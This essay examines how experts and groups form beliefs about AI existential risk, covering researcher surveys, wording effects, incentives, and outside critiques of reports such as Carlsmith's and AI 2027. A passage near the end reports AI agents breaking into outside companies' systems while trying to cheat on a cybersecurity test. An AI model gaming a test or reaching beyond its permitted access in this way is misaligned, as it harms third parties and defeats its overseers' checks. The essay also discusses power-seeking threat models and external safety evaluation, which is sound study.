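Field thinks many skeptics doubt the danger because they don't know the arguments for it. Of the people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), only 15% thought we can always turn an AI off, versus 41% of the rest. Someone who has never heard why an off switch might fail is unlikely to have a good answer to that argument. But only about 25 people knew the concept well, so the 15% is about four people.

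The other explanation is that worry leads people to learn about AI risk. People who find AI frightening read about it, apply for fellowships and learn the vocabulary, while people who find the first few pages unconvincing stop reading. Similarly, people who know astrology's technical terms are probably more likely than others to believe in it.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a larger survey, also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates of it. So the pattern is probably not a fluke of Field's small sample, but both explanations fit the larger survey equally well.

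The safety researchers alone could have produced Field's correlation. They scored about 1.7 points below everyone else on whether the risks are overstated. Suppose they also scored 2.5 points higher on familiarity, which Field measured from 0 to 4, and that familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.4. With 9% of the sample in this group, those two differences would give a correlation of about −0.22, even if knowing the concept made no difference to anyone else's answer. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship program that also funded the survey.

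A skeptic could argue that the most concerned participants may worry because they don't understand the systems, since they knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning. The data support this about as well as they support the claim that skeptics are ignorant.

Field ran a small experiment in which participants read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the passages clearly changed people's views. This is weak evidence against the ignorance explanation, because a short passage can't teach someone a field. The 2023 project was a better test because its skeptics spent weeks on the subject. They hardly changed their views, but most were superforecasters and may not resemble machine-learning researchers.

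To separate the two explanations, someone could randomly assign machine-learning researchers to a long course on AI safety, and safety researchers to a long course on machine learning. If only the first group changed its estimates, ignorance among skeptics would look like the better explanation, though this wouldn't show that the new estimates were more accurate.

### How wording changes the answers

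Grace leads a series of surveys for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents, who had all recently published in leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues randomly gave people different versions of the same question, so differences between the answers are good evidence of how wording affects them.

Half the researchers surveyed estimated how many years it would take until machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer was 17 years. The other half estimated how likely this was within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. Nobody knows which version of the question is more accurate, so the survey's well-known date of 2047 gives equal weight to two sets of answers that differ by a factor of two.

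They also asked about catastrophe in three ways. Each row of the table shows what one random group of respondents judged.

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% | 16.2% |
| Will human inability to control advanced AI cause it? | 10% | 19.4% |
| Will AI advances cause it within the next 100 years? | 5% | 14.4% |

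Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet respondents' mean estimate was higher for loss of control. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. People make the same kind of mistake when they judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A specific story may make an outcome easier to imagine.

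AI researchers seem much less worried about extinction when asked an open question. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can consistently put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name disinformation first. But people will quote the median or the 3% depending on whether they want AI researchers to look alarmed or relaxed.

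The definition of AGI also affects survey answers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, in which 22% thought that AGI already existed. The pollsters defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Under a much stricter definition, LEAP's experts expect AGI around 2050. The two samples also differ, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

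News reports can change the wording again. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed "the next decade" to "this decade", which ends about six years earlier.

### The newest survey of AI researchers

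AI Impacts published the fourth edition of its survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio reports that the forecast for when machines will be able to do every task moved from 2047 to 2042, and the forecast for when every occupation will be automated moved from 2116 to 2098. The two new forecasts are still 56 years apart, even though a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job.

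On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people answer such questions with round numbers like 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few more people choose the higher figure. In the new edition, 51% of respondents across all three wordings gave at least 10%, compared with 41% to 51% in 2023, depending on the wording. Comparisons between editions are more reliable when they include these shares or the mean as well as the median.

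Asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, 34% of the researchers chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. They also worried more about other dangers than about uncontrollable AI. The spread of false information with AI's help was a substantial or extreme concern for 83%, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

Only about 10% of the researchers who received an invitation replied, and their average answer was 18%. If the other 90% would have averaged 5%, the average for the whole group would be about 6%. There is no particular reason to think the missing answers were that low, and when Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 edition, they found no sign of a large effect from this kind of bias. They had also kept the invitation vague and offered $50 to avoid getting replies only from people with strong views about AI risk.

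Selection could bias the figures in either direction. Sarma and colleagues note that the surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. According to Portfolio, the survey probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from. All the answers date from 2024, so they can't reflect events in 2025 or 2026.

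### An audience before and after a talk

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause extinction. After he spoke for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with him. The audience then asked questions.

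Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). They matched the before-and-after answers of 89 people, about half of those who attended. On average, respondents put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it. Their average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

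| Knowledge of the topic before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The table leaves out one person who had known nothing about the topic.)

Newcomers changed their estimates most, and none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The experts' result may be due to chance. If they had been as likely to raise their estimates as the people who knew "a great deal", there would still have been about an 8% chance that none of the ten did. A skeptic might say that the experts saw through the arguments, and Soares's supporters might say that the experts had already heard them. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and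 hearing an hour of new arguments might have led some people to rate their earlier knowledge lower.

The audience wasn't typical. Its average estimate before the talk was about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023, though the question told people to assume that outsiders would largely leave the companies alone, which may have raised the figure. The link between knowledge and worry evidently depends on who is asked. Unlike in Field's survey, people who knew more about the subject were no more worried than the others before the talk, and they were less worried after it. That makes sense if the newcomers who attend a talk with this title are mostly people who are already afraid.

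Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if upward moves are more common than downward ones, at the rate they observed, than if the two are equally common. This is strong evidence that the event changed people's answers, but it isn't evidence that 56.9% is closer to the truth than 50.5%. The rise in confidence doesn't show this either, since the Zurich students also became more confident without their groups becoming significantly more accurate.

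The attendees also knew that they would hear a practiced speaker make a case for alarm, so they should have raised their estimates only to the extent that the case was better than they expected. To see how much of the change was due to the speaker, the organizers could randomly send half of a future audience to an equally good talk by a skeptic. If newcomers at the skeptic's talk lowered their estimates by 12 points, the Harvard result would mostly show that newcomers to a subject tend to believe the first good speaker they hear.

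### Insularity

In 2024 Euan McLean published interviews with 17 AI safety experts about the AI safety movement's mistakes. Some said its members relied too much on theoretical arguments, kept too much to themselves and did too little independent thinking. On strategy, some objected to the movement's support for leading AI companies, and others to its calls for a pause in AI development.

Admissions like these deserve some weight, because people rarely gain by criticizing their own side. But insiders can report only the mistakes they have noticed. If all 17 shared a false assumption about AI, none of them would have mentioned it, and their reports would understate the movement's problems.

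There is also indirect evidence of insularity, since many of the XPT's experts had attended effective altruism meetups. If they learned about AI risk from the same people, the group has fewer independent opinions than its size suggests. This isn't evidence that those opinions are wrong.

Outsiders can be insular too. In Field's survey, 70% of the academics had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. An academic who doesn't know one of the main arguments for concern can't have weighed it, and if most of her colleagues don't know it either, they won't point out the gap. AI companies are publishing less, so outside researchers have fewer chances to check the beliefs of the staff who know the newest systems best.

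### Incentives inside the companies

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about a half, according to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. We can't infer from these figures what most employees think. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and that safety team members are overrepresented.

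The interviews are more useful for what people say about their own position. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduces the risk. That belief may well be true, but motivated reasoning could also produce it, because it lets him keep his job with a clear conscience. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

Employees who hold shares also gain if customers and investors think the product is both powerful and safe, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what it can do and play down what could go wrong. Researchers could test for this by surveying the same employees before and after a sudden change in the value of their shares. This would avoid comparing different kinds of people, but the news that moved the price might also give them good reasons to change their views.

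Competition also puts pressure on beliefs. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working there and at OpenAI, thinks Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" (quoted in International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). If a company's staff are sure that a less careful rival will build dangerous AI anyway, they can believe their own work makes the world safer. Irving disputes part of this reasoning. He thinks the companies overstate how much they need to coordinate, and that any of them could stop on its own.

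Coxon rejects skeptics' common suspicion that AI companies' warnings are a form of advertising. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he writes that executives soften their language for the press and that he hears the same people express fear in private. If the warnings were mainly advertising, executives would probably sound more alarmed in public than in private. His account counts against the advertising theory, but internal messages would be better evidence than one former employee's report of conversations that others can't check.

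### Incentives among critics

People who warn about AI have incentives too. An organization that campaigns against extinction depends on donors who fear it, and its staff would have to find other work if the danger turned out not to be real. An author can't easily take back a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alarm also attracts attention: one of Coxon's posts got 24 million views within days. He gave up his job to speak out, which is good evidence that he was sincere, though sincere people are often wrong.

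Skeptics face similar pressures in the other direction. A writer who has built an audience by mocking AI hype would disappoint those readers by admitting that some of it was justified. Businesses that expect new regulation benefit if lawmakers regard the danger as science fiction. Researchers who study present harms, such as biased or fraudulent uses of AI, compete with work on extinction risk for funding and headlines.

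Experts may also enjoy thinking that everyone else is confused. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of the AI researchers who answered one question thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. They may be right, since they know the research, but this belief also gives them a reason to ignore critics.

### Why a motive doesn't refute an argument

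Once each side has a list of the other's motives, both may be tempted to argue about motives instead of AI risk. The writer C. S. Lewis used the word Bulverism for explaining why someone came to hold a mistaken view without first showing that it is mistaken. For example, a safety researcher's salary may explain why she believes that AI systems will resist being shut down, but it has no bearing on whether they will.

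Motives matter when we have to take someone's word. Suppose a company employee publishes a test showing that her company's model refuses dangerous requests, along with everything needed to repeat the test. Her shares in the company are almost irrelevant, because a rival can run it again. If she says only that the safeguards looked adequate to her, listeners can rely only on her judgment and honesty, and her shares are a good reason for caution. Coxon's report of private fears needs the same caution.

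Even then, a motive only weakens the evidence. If an employee would have called the safeguards adequate whether or not they were, her statement is no evidence either way, and we should go back to what we believed before she spoke rather than conclude that the safeguards are bad. People often make this mistake about AI, for example when they conclude that the danger is small because the people warning about it profit from the attention.

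A group that discounted everyone with a motive would have few people left to listen to. It can make better use of a motive by treating it as a clue to what evidence may be missing, since Kunda's experiments suggest that people who want a conclusion tend to remember selectively rather than ignore the evidence altogether. For example, the group might ask a company which tests its model failed, and ask a worried researcher how many of the models she tested behaved well.

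## Cases of outside criticism in the AI-risk field

A group can also look for missing evidence by asking outsiders. Several AI-risk organizations have paid for criticism since 2021, and others have received it without asking. In each case it matters who had the chance to object, what they found, what changed afterwards, and whether the criticism caused the change. The last is usually the hardest to establish, because people seldom record why they changed their minds.

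### Twelve reviews of one report

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the worry about AI into six claims about the period up to 2070. He gave each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best people at important tasks (65%).
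2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems (80%).
3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

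Multiplying the six gives about 5%.

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, chose reviewers and asked them for their own probabilities. According to the form that Leopold Aschenbrenner filled in, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Carlsmith would see reviewers' answers by default, but reviewers could send other comments privately. Twelve reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their answers, two of them anonymously. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

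The twelve overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to above 77%, a factor of nearly four million, with a median just under 3%. The table covers five of the reviewers, Carlsmith, and a group of superforecasters who reviewed the report later.

| | Claim 1: timelines | Claim 3: alignment is hard | Claim 5: disempowerment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
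| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Superforecasters (May 2023) | 80% | 58% | 5% | 1% |

The split into claims showed where people disagreed. Thorstad thought powerful AI more likely by 2070 than Carlsmith did, and almost all of his doubt came from the later claims. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about each of the first three claims and much less worried about each of the last three.

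Some reviewers objected to splitting the argument into steps. Nate Soares thought that multiplying a long chain of probabilities pushes the answer down, and Lifland made a similar complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. If someone gives each of six steps toward catastrophe an 80% chance, the chance of catastrophe comes to 26%. If she instead lists three things that must all go right for humanity to be safe, and gives each of those 80%, she gets a 51% chance of safety and a 49% chance of catastrophe. The two lists can't both express her view, even though both look reasonable. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, well below the 65% he gave overall.

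This criticism had a small, traceable effect. When the company Good Judgment later recruited 21 superforecasters to review the report, it added a question about the multiplication problem to its questionnaire and referred the forecasters to Soares.

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to his report raising his own estimate from 5% to more than 10%. The change is hard to explain as deference to his reviewers, because seven of the ten reviews that Open Philanthropy published first had put the risk below 5%, and their median was 2%. In a later essay, Carlsmith writes that he noticed a problem with his numbers soon after releasing the report. A 65% chance of powerful AI and a 5% chance of catastrophe implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe given powerful AI. He imagined facing machines that could outdo humanity at science, strategy and persuasion, and expected to be more frightened than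 an 8% risk would warrant.

Carlsmith credits no reviewer in that passage. But Soares and Kokotajlo had both argued for much higher figures, and a reader commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* had called his 5% estimate overconfident. Their objections may have prompted him to check his numbers, or he might have done so anyway.

He left a better record of his reaction to the superforecasters, whose combined estimate was 1%. He wrote that they had shifted his view somewhat, but not much. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how far to trust them on long-run questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he reasoned that if higher numbers from them would have raised his estimate, lower numbers had to reduce it. Any group can use this check by writing down, before a review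 arrives, what it would conclude from a high answer and from a low one.

### Prizes for changing a sponsor's mind

A prize contest can draw criticism from people the sponsor would never have thought to ask. The effective altruism movement held one in 2022, offering $100,000 for criticism of its ideas and organizations, and received more than 300 entries. The judges looked for criticism that was important, novel and useful. One of the top prizes went to Jennifer Lin's review of a well-known AI timelines forecast that estimated how much computing a machine would need by comparing it with the human brain. The prize shows that the judges thought highly of her review, but not that anyone who relied on the forecast changed a decision.

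The Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for work that informed its views on AI. In September 2022 it published its own probabilities, including a 15% chance of catastrophe from loss of control if people developed AGI by 2070. The prizes ranged from $15,000 to $1.5 million, with the largest for work that moved a probability a long way. FTX collapsed that November, before the fund had awarded them, so nobody learned whether the prizes would have worked.

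Because the sponsor named its figure in advance, it couldn't easily pretend afterwards to have agreed with the critic all along. But the rule rewarded essays for changing that figure, whether or not the change made it more accurate. If 15% was about right, the essays that qualified for the largest prizes would have made the fund's beliefs worse. The sponsor could also have saved a lot of money by refusing to change its estimate.

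Open Philanthropy (2023) held a smaller contest, which it called the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's competition, and offered $225,000 for six winning essays. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, had said that Open Philanthropy wanted to keep testing its arguments about AI. Open Philanthropy's own staff judged the essays. An essay could score well by changing a judge's estimate or certainty, clarifying a concept, or identifying a crux.

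One reader asked for a broader judging panel for the contest, because Open Philanthropy's staff have strong and unusual views about AI. The organizer replied with the same worry about groupthink and hoped that the contest would do a little to counter it. The organizer also predicted that most entries would come from people who already shared the staff's outlook, and admitted that the judges might fail to recognize an excellent point from someone who didn't.

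The contest drew 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six prizes, two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. Bates won one of the $25,000 prizes for *Dissolving AI Risk*. Schukraft announced a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the XPT.

The winning essays were more skeptical of AI risk than the staff were, but Schukraft told readers not to take them as "collectively moving our views a ton". The judges had looked for the best challenges to their own view, so they picked essays that disagreed with it. Schukraft added that other employees might have chosen different winners. One reader then asked whether any entry had changed a judge's mind. The judges could have answered this if each had recorded an estimate before and after reading.

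Schukraft's candor counts in the sponsor's favor, because it would have been easy to claim that spending $225,000 had greatly changed the staff's views. The staff may also have been right not to change their views, since they had probably seen most of the arguments already.

### A reader's correction to the LEAP report

Critics sometimes find a mistake that people can recognize whatever their view of AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute published its first LEAP results in November 2025, it announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks.

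A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected first to the choice of scenarios. Respondents had to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The reader thought this was extremely fast progress, and that offering it as the lowest option would raise people's expectations.

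About a week later the reader noticed a more basic issue. The institute had asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. It hadn't asked for the probability of each scenario. The reader compared this with an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning. Her chance could be 70% or 90%.

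The difference can be large here too. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance of clearly rapid progress, in which case 90% of panelists will choose "rapid". She thinks there is a 90% chance of something slower, but expects 15% of panelists to choose "rapid" even then, because people read such descriptions differently. The share she should expect is

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.15 = 0.225$$

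or about 23%, although she gives clearly rapid progress only a 10% chance. The two numbers would match if she expected the panel to be unanimous and reported her average expectation. But someone who thinks unanimous agreement on "rapid" has a 51% chance might instead report the likeliest share, which is 100%.

One of the report's authors replied in the discussion, accepting that the results needed the words "best matching" and promising to add them. He defended the use of three scenarios, saying a longer list would have tired respondents, and added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. At first he also defended calling the answers probabilities. The reader couldn't change his mind about this, and gave a blogger who writes as titotal much of the credit for later changing it.

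By December 2 the institute had reworded the report to say that the average expert thought 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario. It also corrected its forum post. We can trace the change with some confidence because the objection, the discussion and the new wording are all dated and concern the same sentence. The correction was modest. It changed the description of what the 23% figure measures, but left the figure and the scenarios as they were.

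The case shows how much outside review can depend on one persistent person. The panel had hundreds of members, and everyone who answered the question had seen its wording. Perhaps several of them noticed the problem in the report but didn't think it worth raising.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

Titotal had already published a much longer critique that year. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland, Scott Alexander and two colleagues released *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI surpasses people at nearly everything by the end of 2027. A statistical model supported the story by estimating when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the programming work of a leading AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. One part of the model extrapolated METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete.

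In June, titotal, who works as a physicist, examined the model's equations and code. One of the main objections concerned a version of the growth curve in which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time *T*, then *n* doublings take

$$T\left(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}\right) = 10\,T\,(1 - 0.9^{\,n})$$

This never exceeds 10*T*, however large *n* becomes. If the first doubling takes six months, AI can therefore do tasks of unlimited length within five years, regardless of what it can do today.

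A simple case shows how little the starting point matters. Suppose AI counts as a superhuman coder once it can do tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of work. The table gives the time needed to reach that level if the first doubling of task length takes six months.

| AI can now do tasks of | If every doubling takes six months | If each doubling is 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 44 months | 32 months |
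| One second | 115 months | 52 months |

Starting with an AI 3,600 times less capable delays the result by nearly six years on the ordinary curve, but by only about 20 months on the accelerating one. The output of such a model depends mostly on the assumption about acceleration built into it. Titotal thought that this assumption had too little justification and that the model fit the historical data poorly.

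Kokotajlo and Lifland publicly conceded several mistakes and some poor communication, promised to fix most of them, and paid titotal $500. But they denied that the critique moved their median forecast much or undermined their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They have a point, because the conclusion could be true even if the model is faulty. However, the faults remove one reason for believing it, and a reader who had relied mainly on the model should have become less confident.

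In December 2025 they and their colleagues published a new model, which put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had. They attributed most of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before that point. Titotal had criticized how the old model handled this speed-up, so the critique may have contributed. But the forecasters had also had eight more months to watch AI's progress and hear from other critics, so presumably even they can't tell how much of the change was due to titotal.

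They then graded their own predictions, which is rare in this field. In February 2026 they estimated that, on the quantities they could measure, AI had advanced during 2025 at about 65% of the speed their scenario implied. At that speed, an event the scenario placed in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would take about 49 months and arrive in spring 2029.

AI 2027 chose how to grade itself, but it had published its predictions beforehand, so others could check the result. The grading doesn't settle the argument with titotal, who had criticized its model without offering a rival date. One slow year is compatible with an accelerating curve, and AI could have kept to the predicted pace for a while even if the model was badly built.

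### Outside reviews of a company's risk report

In the cases so far, critics could read everything they needed. But a company that assesses the danger from its own AI knows much more than its critics do, and, as Barrett and colleagues point out, it usually wants to conclude that its system is safe.

Anthropic asked METR to review a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work or otherwise cause harm on their own initiative. In its October 2025 review, which it mentions in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR largely accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the reasoning. METR's *Featured Research* lists two further reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, from March and May 2026. Repeated reviews give a reviewer time to learn how a company works, but they also give it a reason to protect the relationship.

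METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went further, because METR wrote the assessment itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and see unpublished evidence. According to METR, the companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report. METR also stated that the companies hadn't kept readers from seeing anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers can't verify that statement, but METR has staked its reputation on it.

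In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also reached outside organizations' systems during tests. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

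Evaluators had long asked for this kind of access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Much also depends on a company's procedures, which nobody can test from outside. Apollo Research is itself an evaluator and gains work if companies agree, but the argument about timing holds regardless. It is unclear whether the argument led to the promises, because the incidents had also embarrassed both companies and researchers had recently left Anthropic with public warnings.

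Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun work. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms. Six METR employees have desks at the company and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, with a few exceptions, such as customer data, conversations with lawyers and model design. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

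Accenture, which Anthropic also named as an evaluator, is less obviously independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two companies already run a business group together. Some evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate an AI company while having other significant business with it.

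CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for how they had handled sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If staff are afraid to speak, an evaluator who relies on them to point out problems would learn less, even with full access to the company's computers.

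On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. He thinks OpenAI may have met the weaker commitment in the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on outside auditing that several companies signed in September.

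Evaluators' access has changed a good deal in a short time, but it will affect a company's beliefs only if the company acts on what evaluators tell it. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the arrangement may achieve little if findings don't influence decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims by the developer. This would make the evaluators' influence easier to trace, since everyone could see which claims the company withdrew.

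### What the sponsors controlled

In every case, the group under criticism kept control of something important.

| Case | Who chose the critics | What the critics could see | Who decided whether they were right | Who could publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's report | Open Philanthropy | The whole report | Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy, if the reviewer agreed |
| 2023 worldviews contest | Anyone could enter | Public information | Open Philanthropy's staff | The entrants |
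| LEAP question | Nobody | The published report | The institute | The critics |
| AI 2027 model | Nobody | The published model and code | The model's authors | The critics |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Most of what staff can see | METR for its findings, Anthropic for its decisions | METR, with limited cuts |

The sponsor of a contest can allow anyone to enter and still control the outcome, because it writes the question and picks the judges. The *AI Worldviews Contest Rules* name Open Philanthropy as promoter, sponsor and administrator. The unsolicited critics had the most freedom, since they chose their own subject and published when they liked. Their dissent was also clearly sincere, and in laboratory studies sincere dissent worked better than assigned dissent. But they could examine only what the groups had already made public. METR's team at Anthropic can see far more, but only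 as long as Anthropic permits it. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and whom the banks can't ask to leave, but it admits that the comparison is imperfect.

These cases can't show how much outside criticism improves a group's beliefs, because none has a comparison group. Carlsmith might have doubled his estimate without any reviews, and *AI 2027* would probably have received a new model sooner or later. It's also unclear whether Carlsmith's new estimate is better than his old one. Only the LEAP correction fixed something that was plainly wrong.

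The cases that people hear about are also unrepresentative. Suppose 100 groups invite criticism and 20 of them change something as a result. If half of those 20 write about it, but only one in ten of the other 80 do, readers will see 10 successes and 8 failures and think that criticism works more than half the time instead of one time in five. Criticism can also have effects that stay hidden, such as when a funder quietly drops a grant after reading a good critique.

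An organization that publishes many forecasts could run an experiment on outside criticism, which would give better evidence than anecdotes. It could send a random half of its draft reports to outside reviewers, record its probabilities before and after revision, and later compare the two halves' Brier scores on the questions that had resolved. The other half would show how much its authors improve their drafts without outside review.
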